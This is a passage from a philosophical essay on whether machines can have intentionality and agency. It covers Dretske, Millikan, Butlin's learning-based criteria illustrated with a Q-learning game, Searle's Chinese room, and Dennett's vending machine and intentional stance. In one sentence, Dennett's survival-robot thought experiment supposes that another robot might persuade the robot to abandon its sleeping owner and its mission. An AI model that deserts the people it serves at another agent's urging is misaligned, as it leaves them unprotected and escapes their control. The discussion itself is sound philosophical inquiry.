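Ludwig calls this the most promising solution so far but argues that it fails. One of his objections is that beliefs, like Jay's about Sally, are not tied to particular movements. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back, or start planning your downfall. C got its content by coming to cause pecking, and that history would not explain any new behavior C causes. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the creature's other states. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a role.

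He also argues that C's content cannot be what made C cause pecking, because C represents pellets only once it has come to cause pecking. Only its earlier indication of pellets could have done that. One might reply that citing the content is a way of pointing to this earlier indication, but Ludwig asks why we should not then just cite the indication. This is a serious problem, because Dretske set out to show that content itself makes a difference, and his account seems to give that role to a past correlation.

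Ludwig's remaining objection is that when we ask why someone did something, we do not seem to be asking about the distant past. If we came to believe that a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. Butlin considers the similar case of "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, and accepts that it would not be an agent straight away. Anyone who ties content to history must accept a conclusion like this, though many people will find it hard to believe.

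### Millikan on selected function

Ruth Millikan also explains representation by function, but on her account evolution as well as learning can supply the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, in theories of this kind, a thing's function is roughly whatever earlier things of its type did that led to their selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A gland whose function is to secrete a hormone keeps that function even if damage stops it from secreting any.

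Selection matters because a looser definition of function would count effects that aren't functions. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is any effect that explains why the thing is there. Butlin cites Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a gas leak that persists because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak is still there, but it is not the leak's function.

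Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the creature or mechanism that uses it. David Papineau applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, which helps if there is a leopard about; look up when they hear another, which helps if there is an eagle; and look down when they hear a third, which helps if there is a snake. On this analysis, the first call means that there is a leopard because that is when running into the trees helps the listener survive.

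Dretske asks what a state indicated while the creature was learning, whereas Millikan asks what must be true for the use of that state to succeed. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a nervous monkey gives the leopard call at every rustle in the grass, and nine times out of ten there is no leopard. The call does not indicate a leopard in Dretske's sense, because the probability of a leopard is far below 1. On Millikan's account, it can still mean that there is a leopard if the rare correct calls save enough lives to explain why monkeys respond to it. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, but in ways that point towards a better theory.

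Dretske did not think evolution was enough to make behaviour an action. One of his examples was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but Dretske denied that the plant was acting, because it had not learned to do this. Dennett objected that it was unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement.

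Dretske also applied his requirement to machines, concluding in 1993 that genuine intelligence could not be artificial because it has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in neural networks.

### Two ways of training a machine

Butlin tests Dretske's account on two kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, trainers give a system many inputs, each paired with the correct output, and the system adjusts to make its outputs more like the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies correct outputs. After each action, the system receives a numerical reward, which may be zero, and enters a new situation that depends partly on what it did.

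In a very small game, the player starts in a hall and can either take a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the game, or go down to a cellar, which is worth no points. The cellar contains a chest, and opening it is worth 10 points and ends the game.

To train a system on this game by supervised learning, we give it two examples: in the hall, go down; in the cellar, open the chest. Suppose that in the hall it starts equally likely to take the coin or go down. Each time we show it the hall example, it becomes a little more likely to go down. We can show the examples in any order, and the system never needs to learn that going down leads to the cellar.

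A method of reinforcement learning called Q-learning works differently. The system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, which we can write as Q(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in situation *s*. After acting, it calculates an error:

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward it has just received, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ makes later rewards count somewhat less than immediate ones. The system then adjusts its old estimate by a fraction of the error.

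Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update covers half of the error. While exploring, the system happens to go down and open the chest three times running. Its estimates change like this:

| | Going down from the hall | Opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one game | 0 | 5 |
| After two games | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three games | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 9 | 10 |

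The system learns nothing about going down from the first game, because it receives no points for doing so and does not yet expect any in the cellar. In the second game, it expects 5 points from the chest, so its estimate for going down rises by half of 0.9 × 5. Credit for the chest passes back to the earlier action that made it possible. The estimate for taking the coin cannot rise above 1, so the system learns to give up the coin.

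Both systems meet Dretske's conditions. Each has inner states that correlate with being in the hall or the cellar, each learns to produce certain outputs when it is in those states, and the learning depends on this correlation. Butlin's own examples are larger systems. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned by supervised training to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training led that pattern to produce the output "panda". AlexNet is therefore an agent by Dretske's criteria. Butlin thinks this is the wrong result, because AlexNet sorts pictures without pursuing any goal. DQN, a system that learned by reinforcement to play Atari video games at a human level, seems a much better candidate for agency.

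Butlin's remedy is to amend the criteria. On the amended account, an entity is an agent if and only if:

1. it has come to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs, through a process in which learning plays a part; and
2. that process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

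The Q-learner meets the second condition, since it learned to go down because going down leads to the chest. AlexNet does not, because labelling one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would ignore any such effect. For the same reason, Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents.

The small game is also a severe test of this amendment. After training, the supervised system and the Q-learner behave identically, yet Butlin accepts that only the Q-learner is an agent on his account. Going down is useful in both cases, but in the supervised system its usefulness influenced only whoever wrote the training examples, not how the system learned. Butlin also holds that a system remains an agent after its training ends, because what it learned still explains what it does.

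A critic might prefer to distinguish the two systems by what they contain now. In this game, the Q-learner stores the number 9 for going down and 1 or less for the coin, while the supervised system stores no estimates of reward. But some other forms of reinforcement learning store only a tendency to choose each action, so this difference will not always exist. Butlin doubts that accounts based on what happens just before an output can separate AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds.

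The amendment makes the bird an awkward case. Butlin says that systems built for bandit problems, where the task is to find which of several options gives the most reward and choosing one does not change the situation, are not generally agents. The bird's task is rather similar, since it pecks and gets food, and nothing in the example depends on what it sees next. The bird presumably still counts as an agent, because real birds can also learn sequences of actions, but then its pecking counts as an action because of a capacity that plays no part in the example.

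DQN weakens one of Ludwig's objections to Dretske, his doubt that reinforcement could recruit a state for a flexible role. DQN learned from changes in the score to play games in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. In these games, the right response to the ball's position depends on where the paddle is. This is far less flexible than the open-ended effects of believing that one has been insulted, but it is more than a fixed link between one state and one movement.

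Meeting Butlin's criteria does not settle whether a system acts intentionally in the standard theory's sense. Butlin offers an account of minimal agency, which he says does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Training gives the Q-learner a goal in the sense of a standard of success, which is scoring more points, but the standard theory requires an internal state that represents the goal. Butlin sets questions about representation aside.

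### Disagreement about content

The obvious objection to realism is that there is no agreed theory of what gives a state its content. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers, where Fodor taught for many years. They said it was accepted wisdom there that the project of explaining content in natural terms had failed, and that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress. Even if that is right, realists still do not know exactly what to look for inside a machine.

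Realists can reply that a thing may have a definite nature before anyone has discovered it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, and defenders of theories like Millikan's think of beliefs in the same way. The comparison helps less with machines, because people agreed on many samples of water but disagree about whether any machine has beliefs.

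A more practical reply is to apply several theories at once. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from rival theories. The system's inner states must carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selection process. If a system meets all five, it matters less which theory is right. They argue that language models meet all five, but they leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

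Function-based theories also have trouble settling exactly what a state means, a problem philosophers usually illustrate with a frog. When a fly passes, a state in the frog's visual system causes its tongue to shoot out. The state might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or just that there is something small, dark and moving. A frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun, which is a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food" but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

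Natural selection does not obviously decide whether a frog's inner state represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor grants for the sake of argument that snapping at flies is an adaptation, but he doubts that this shows what the response is for. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies, and flies were food. A frog that snapped at one was snapping at all three, and would have left the same number of descendants whichever way we describe its target. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Marc Artiga calls this kind of problem indeterminacy, which a theory suffers from if it supports several contents where science and common sense support only one.

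This problem threatens the realist claim that a belief causes behaviour because of its content. If there is no fact about which content a state has, it is hard to see how the claim could be true.

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls indeterminacy the main objection to function-based theories and notes that their defenders respond to it in contrasting ways. Millikan bases the state's content on how the frog uses it. Swallowing the thing helps the frog only if it is food, so the state means "food" and is in error when a pellet causes it. Karen Neander bases the content on the mechanism that produces the state. That mechanism's job is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state means, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly even though its catch is not food. Each answer yields a definite content, but realists have no agreed theory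 for choosing between them.

Another response is to accept that the content of a simple creature's states is somewhat indeterminate. We distinguish "fly" from "food", but perhaps nothing a frog does depends on the difference. A creature that could learn to leave pellets alone, or that looked for flies when hungry and ignored them when full, would give us more reason to prefer one content over the others. On this view, a state's content becomes more definite as the creature does more with it, which fits the realist requirement that beliefs combine with other states. It also means that realists can say least about the simplest machines.

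Dennett accepts indeterminacy more widely. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan describes his view that we interpret evolution's purposes just as we interpret people's, so there is always some freedom in how we read either. She rejects this, even though both rely on natural selection to explain the mind. If Dennett is right, realists cannot avoid interpretation by appealing to what a state was selected for.

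AlexNet's training set a standard for its outputs, but this may not make the content of its states any more determinate than the frog's. The state that leads to the output "panda" has the function of picking out whatever the trainers labelled "panda", so it is a mistake when a picture of a badger produces this output. But the labels do not determine whether the state is about pandas, pictures of pandas, or a pattern of black and white patches that happened to occur in all the labelled pictures. The trainers had pandas in mind, but it is doubtful whether their intentions can settle what a state of the machine is about.

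## Whether a machine's meanings are its own or its designer's

AlexNet's trainers chose the label "panda", so any meaning its states have may seem to come from them. John Searle claimed something similar about computers in general, using a distinction between three kinds of intentionality. Jay's belief that Sally will be at the party has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about Sally regardless of how anyone interprets it. The words "Sally will be there" on a piece of paper have derived intentionality, because they are about her only because of how English speakers use them. An automatic door has only as-if intentionality, because nothing in it is about anything and people are speaking figuratively when they say it "knows" when to open.

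As Jafarov (2019) explains in *Intentionality and Perception*, Searle applies only the notion of intrinsic intentionality, which many philosophers call "original" intentionality, to mental states. In Searle's view, a computer's states have at most derived intentionality. When a calculator displays "4", the figure means the number four to the person reading it but means nothing to the calculator.

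### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer that he did not, although the story leaves this out. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

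Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he does not know, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out of the room in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and those he passes out are answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs:

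1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. As far as the program goes, a computer that runs it has nothing the man lacks.
6. So a computer does not understand Chinese just because it runs the program.

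The man in Searle's Chinese room could follow any set of formal rules without learning what the symbols mean, so the details of the program make no difference. Fodor had required computation to respond only to the form of symbols. Searle argues that form alone never supplies meaning, so any meaning a computer's symbols have must come from the people who program and use it.

Searle's argument is about programs, not machines in general. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and allowed that people might build another by duplicating its causal powers, perhaps with a different chemistry. He compared intentionality to lactation. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

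The best-known objection, the systems reply, denies the second premise. It holds that the man is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

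In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied by comparing the case to Jekyll and Hyde, who share one body. Mr Hyde, who carries out the rules, does not understand Chinese, but the process he carries out, which McCarthy calls Dr Jekyll, might understand it if it met certain other conditions. Searle had anticipated this sort of reply. He said that the supposed second subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another, and that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives the right answers. By that standard, he argued, one could also describe the stomach as processing information and credit it with understanding.

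McCarthy's reply shows that the memorising version of Searle's argument does not prove that nothing in the man understands Chinese, because a person can contain a process without knowing what that process knows. To decide whether anything in him does understand it, we need to know what those "other conditions" are.

In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot, receives its symbols from a television camera and moves the robot's arms and legs. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before.

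Realists like Fodor and Dretske give the robot reply more weight than Searle does. They think a state gets its content from its relations to things outside the system, and the robot's camera supplies such relations. Whether the man inside knows about them seems irrelevant, since a nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain does not know what it is connected to. Searle admits that we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, but says we would stop once we knew that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But nerves and muscles account for a person's movements too, and we do not stop ascribing beliefs to people when we learn this.

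### Consciousness as a condition

Searle later tied intrinsic intentionality to consciousness. According to his Connection Principle, an unconscious state can be mental only if it could in principle become conscious. His argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A person who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, even though reaching for one is reaching for the other. Searle holds that no evidence about behaviour or the brain could fully settle which the person wants. The difference exists only from the person's own point of view, so a state that could never be part of a conscious point of view cannot have such specific content. If he is right, a machine that could not be conscious could not have beliefs, however well its inner states were organised.

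A realist can deny that thinking of a thing in a particular way requires consciousness. On Fodor's theory, having two symbols for one thing is enough for thinking of it in two ways, as with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for Venus. A machine could store two symbols for Venus and use them differently, for example by pointing its telescope when the first comes up and doing nothing when the second does. Searle would say that these symbols present the planet in different ways only to someone who interprets them. But he would then need to show that only consciousness could make the difference, which the realist denies.

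Searle treats consciousness as the foundation of intentionality. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, reverses this order and treats consciousness as an advanced phenomenon. Another response is that the word "mental" matters less than Searle thinks. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether the deeply unconscious rules and representations they study count as mental. A defender of the standard theory of action can respond similarly, since the theory requires states with content that cause behaviour, whether or not we call them mental.

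A realist who rejects the Connection Principle can still agree with Searle that no program is sufficient by itself for intentionality. Two computers might run the same program while one receives its data from a weather station and the other from a stock exchange. If content depends on what a state is connected to, their symbols could mean different things, so the program alone would not determine what they mean. Unlike Searle, this realist holds that a program with the right connections or history might be sufficient for intentionality, whether or not the machine is conscious.

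### Derived agency

A parallel argument applies to agency. Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a course page, introduces it with the example of Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires at anyone who opens his door. If the gun kills the postman, the killing is Ted's doing. Ted then builds an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends, and adds a face whenever he opens the door and talks normally with a visitor. One day the usual postman is ill, and the robot, working exactly as Ted designed it, shoots his substitute. We would send Ted to a secure hospital and the robot to the scrap heap. The argument generalises from this case:

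1. An agent must have original agency, which it does not owe to anybody else.
2. Anything that somebody has designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine must have a designer and a program.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

Our reaction to Ted's robot shows whom we hold responsible, not whether the robot acts. If Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers, we would blame him and not the dog, but we would still say that the dog wanted to bite the postman and saw where he was. The example therefore does not give the second premise enough support.

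In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) looks for that support in Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers cannot act. For Baker, an agent must be able to form intentions, and forming an intention means thinking, with endorsement, "I shall do this", which requires a first-person perspective. She argued that a machine can use only rules and the data that people feed into it, and that no amount of outside information about oneself amounts to knowing that one is the person it describes.

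Berkich replies first that Baker's requirements for an intention are too strict, because neither the pro attitude nor the belief in Davidson's account has to include the thought "I". A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing would lose time he needed to escape. Davidson's account does seem to require the caveman to believe that *he* will escape by climbing, but Berkich answers that he needs only to represent himself in some way, which is possible without self-consciousness. Baker later came to a similar view, allowing that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where it buried a bone without having a concept of itself.

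Berkich also replies that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to notching the plastic disc that steers a wind-up toy car, where whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. But the car could instead have an echo-locator and a disc that notches itself in response to obstacles, or it could keep the discs that work, discard the rest and copy new ones from those it has kept. Real programs learn and evolve in comparable ways, and can end up using information that no programmer had. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and slopes and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention of the crudest sort, and admits that it would take further argument to show that a machine can have beliefs and pro attitudes at all.

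The course page's reply to the point about learning is that a machine trained by reward and punishment derives its agency from whoever rewards and punishes it. But by that standard, a child's agency would derive from its parents and teachers. If a child can become an agent through an upbringing that other people planned, being shaped by other people's purposes does not rule out being an agent.

Popa takes a more moderate position in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She ascribes a kind of agency to AI systems because they can identify and pursue goals without anyone controlling them at the time. But their goals come from people, whereas an animal's goals of surviving and reproducing do not. Her example is a program that monitors its users' mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk that a user will self-harm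 and advises the user accordingly. How the software works cannot alone explain this choice, which makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa regards any goals that such a system sets for itself as sub-goals that serve the ones in its design.

Popa concludes that AI systems are not morally responsible for what they do, and that we should look for responsibility among the people who design, approve and use them. One can accept this and still think that a machine has goals of its own, as a dog does. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without granting it personhood or relieving people of responsibility.

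The origin of a goal also doesn't settle whether the system has it. The designers of the Q-learner in the coin-and-chest game decided that the chest was worth 10 points, but the system goes to the cellar because of its own stored estimates. If those estimates are too crude to count as a desire, that is because of what they are and what they do, and the same would be true of an animal that had only estimates like these.

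### The vending machine and the survival robot

Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) begins with an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, that we might describe as meaning "this is a US quarter". Certain metal discs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. But only the purposes of its designers, owners and users make the machine a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters-or-discs.

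Now someone takes the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 had the same size, weight and metal as US quarters. The machine accepts both coins, exactly as it did before, but which cases count as mistakes has changed:

| What the machine accepts | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| A Panamanian quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
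| A metal disc | Mistake | Mistake |

For Dennett, what the machine's state means when it accepts its first quarter-balboa depends on how the machine came to be in Panama. If the local drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it has identified the coin correctly. If it arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody decides to put the machine to use. Searle and Fodor could agree with this, because they think a vending machine has only derived intentionality, but they reject Dennett's claim that the same rules apply to people.

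To persuade them, he supposes that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401. Nobody will be around to look after you, so you build a robot to carry the capsule. It has to find energy, move out of danger, make plans that you cannot foresee, and compete or cooperate with other people's robots. Its plans may turn out badly for you. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you and its mission. Yet if no artefact has original intentionality, this robot only behaves as if it plans and decides.

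Dennett then points out that our situation is much the same. Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes, and our interests can diverge from those of our genes just as the robot's can diverge from yours. If the robot's intentionality is derived because a design process gave it its purposes, so is ours. It comes from natural selection, which has no purposes in mind and represents nothing. On this view, a shopping list in a person's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

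Dennett draws two conclusions that he expects people to dislike. The first is that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, since a change in their function could change their meaning without our noticing. The second is that when two interpretations of a thought fit its function equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is correct.

Dennett himself raises a difficulty for the claim that our intentionality derives from natural selection. Selection seems to be a clear case of as-if intentionality, so how could real meaning come from it? He answers that selection is sensitive to reasons without representing them, as when it favoured hearts for pumping blood. This makes it plausible that selection explains how creatures with intentionality came to exist. But a written word gets its meaning from people who already mean something, and natural selection has no meaning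 of its own to pass on. "Derived" therefore means something different in the two cases, and deriving their intentionality from selection does not make our thoughts like words on a page.

### Bennett's objection

Jonathan Bennett, who broadly agreed with Dennett, denied that we need to know where a creature came from to say what it thinks. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that people ascribed beliefs and desires to each other for centuries before anybody had a theory of evolution. The way people and animals behaved in different surroundings justified these ascriptions.

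Dennett argues for bringing in evolution because of the problem of error, which the frog and the air-gun pellet also raise. Bennett's example is an animal that usually catches flies but sometimes snaps up a piece of bark blown past by the wind. For Dennett, the animal has mistaken the bark for a fly if natural selection favoured the behaviour because it led to eating flies. Bennett thinks we can usually tell whether it made a mistake by watching what else it does. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, then its goal is flies, and snapping up the bark was a mistake.

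Bennett also finds the vending machine a poor comparison. Its owners' wishes concern what they now want it to do, whereas evolutionary facts concern how an animal came to exist. The machine is so simple that we lose nothing by saying it never makes mistakes, but this does not imply that complex animals never make them. The machine also has no goal, since it does nothing to get coins. Dennett replied in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that he had deliberately chosen a simple device so that everyone would agree there was no deep fact about its errors. He challenged his critics to say which feature of more complicated creatures supplies such a fact. He also said that another theorist might see Bennett's single goal as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes.

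This reply does not defeat Bennett's objection. He needs to show only that behaviour can give us grounds for calling something a mistake, and the example of the flies and the bark shows this without appealing to evolution. He does not need to find a deep fact behind every thought, because he agrees with Dennett that thoughts can be indeterminate.

History has a different role in Bennett's account. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb to get food. To expect it to dig when the food is underground, we need some reason to think that its abilities belong together, and that it was not just a coincidence that each of them led to food. Natural selection or the animal's own learning could provide this reason. Bennett adds in passing that one form of special creation would also do. If a designer has given a robot many ways of finding energy, we have a similar reason to expect it to find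 energy in a new way.

### What survives of the distinction

A state that means something only to the people who use it differs from a state that the system itself uses. The vending machine's state is of the first kind, since its meaning changed in Panama only because its owners' purposes changed. The survival robot's states are of the second kind. In 2300, its designer is asleep and everyone else who knew its purpose is dead, but the robot still has to tell where it can find energy. If it goes to a place where there is none, it has made a mistake that matters to its own plans, whatever anybody thinks its states mean. AlexNet is closer to the vending machine, because it does nothing with the output "panda", which is useful only to the people who read its labels.

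The difference is probably one of degree, because a robot may use some of its states itself and leave others for people to interpret. Being designed cannot be what separates the vending machine from the robot, since people designed both.

A realist could still deny that the robot has beliefs on the grounds that it is not conscious, its states lack the right structure or it has never learned anything. Each might be a good reason, but none depends on the robot having been designed. Searle allowed that an artificial nervous system could think, and even Dretske, who held that a newly built machine has no original intentionality, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire it through learning. Realists who tie content to history have more trouble with swampman, who has no history, than with a designed robot, whose parts are there because of what they do.

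## Instrumentalism and the intentional stance

A stranger who met the survival robot in 2300 could not ask anybody how it works, but could still predict much of its behavior by supposing that it wants energy and knows where to find some. Dennett built his account of belief on this kind of prediction. He began with a simpler machine, a chess computer, and asked how an opponent might predict its next move.

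### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. An opponent who takes the physical stance works out the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of the last move through the whole machine until it prints a reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anybody to do it. People mostly take the physical stance towards computers that have gone wrong. Predicting that an unplugged computer will not reply requires no knowledge of chess or of the program.

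An opponent who takes the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that each part will work as designed. The parts may be as large as a routine that generates possible moves or as small as a transistor. Someone who knows the program can predict the machine's move by following the instructions. We take the same stance towards an alarm clock when we predict from its setting when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2013), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argue that the design stance is really two stances, one concerned with what a designer intended and the other with what a thing is for, and that it does not fit neatly between the physical and intentional stances.

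From the intentional stance, the opponent asks which move would be best for the computer, given the rules, its goals and its information about the position. This assumes that the computer is working and well designed. The prediction therefore fails when a weakness in the program makes the computer overlook the best move, a mistake the opponent could foresee from the design stance by following the program's instructions.

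Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance. Exact moves are now harder to predict from the intentional stance, because the best programs play better than any human. But we can still confidently predict that such a program will not give its queen away for nothing and will beat us.

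One person can take all three stances towards the same computer: the intentional stance while playing against it, the design stance while improving its program, and the physical stance while repairing it.

Dennett considered it a small step from saying the computer has information and goals to saying it has beliefs and desires. Somebody who owns an encyclopaedia in a language they cannot read has the information in it only in a weak sense. The computer must have its information in a stronger sense, since we expect it to use that information to choose its moves.

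### The rules of attribution

In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out the procedure in more detail. First we decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Then we:

1. ascribe the beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put it in a position to learn;
2. ascribe the desires it ought to have, which for a person start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever the person thinks is good for them or is the best means to something else they want;
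3. predict that it will do what is rational, given those beliefs and desires.

Suppose the computer could capture your knight but would lose a rook a few moves later as a result. It has information about the whole board, so we ascribe to it the belief that capturing the knight will lose the rook. It has the goal of winning, and a rook helps it win, so we ascribe to it a desire to keep the rook. We then predict that it will not capture the knight.

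We have to work out a system's beliefs and desires together. We cannot tell which truths matter to it without some idea of what it wants. Anyone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but we do not expect them to know it, because it does not interest them. Behaviour alone does not show what a system believes or wants. When a man stands under a tree, we have to assume that he wants to stay dry before we can treat this as evidence that he believes it is raining, and we have to assume that he believes the tree will shelter him before we can treat it as evidence that he wants to stay dry. Dennett avoids this circularity by assuming that people generally believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances.

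The rule for beliefs covers only truths, but people also have false beliefs. Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumour because they correctly believe that Jones told them and that Jones is fairly clever.

We need to attribute false beliefs to an agent to predict its behaviour correctly when it is mistaken. Suppose we reward a man for pressing the button under the longer of two lines, and then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. He will press the button under the line that looks longer. An observer who relied on the actual lengths would predict his behaviour incorrectly.

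The rule for action depends on what counts as rational. Dennett begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard when a system makes mistakes, but he declines to define rationality. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that two observers could therefore take the intentional stance towards the same system and expect different actions. This matters mainly when several actions make sense, unlike in the example of the knight and the rook, where only one does. If a system is irrational too often, its beliefs, desires and actions no longer fit together well enough for us to predict its behaviour, and we have to go back to the design stance.

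### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett holds that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". Such a system has a particular belief if that belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. People, most animals, chess computers and, as a limiting case, thermostats all count as believers on this view.

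The thesis seems to cover everything else too. Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is lecturing. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly.

He answers that the stance does not help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. With the chess computer, we did not know what it would do about the knight until we considered what it knew and wanted.

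But what we can predict without the intentional stance depends on how clever we are. A good engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat, and a much cleverer being might not need it to predict us. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They see Wall Street as a vast collection of particles, and can calculate days ahead which ink marks will record the closing prices. If a lectern has no beliefs because we can predict it without ascribing any, then people would seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

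Dennett replies that the Martians would miss an objective pattern, however accurate their predictions. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He could have dialled with the other hand or used different words, or another broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. The Martians would not see that all these events are ways of ordering 500 shares.

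He then imagines a contest. A Martian and a human hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate such things as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

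The Martians could use physics to discover that many different finger movements have the same effect on the market, but in doing so they would be confirming that the pattern exists. They also cannot avoid the intentional stance altogether. As Dennett notes, a Martian who makes a bet with someone is treating that person as having beliefs and desires.

### Patterns as shorter descriptions

To say that the Martians have missed a pattern, we need to know what makes a pattern real. Dennett takes up this question in *Real Patterns* with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows black and white bars. We could send somebody this picture by listing the colour of every dot, which would take 900 bits, where a bit is a single choice between two options. The rule "ten black, ten white, repeat" would be much shorter.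 If some dots break the rule, we can add a list of exceptions.

Suppose that stating the rule takes 100 bits. The exceptions take more bits the more ways there are of choosing that many dots from 900. With the most efficient code, the approximate figures are:

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
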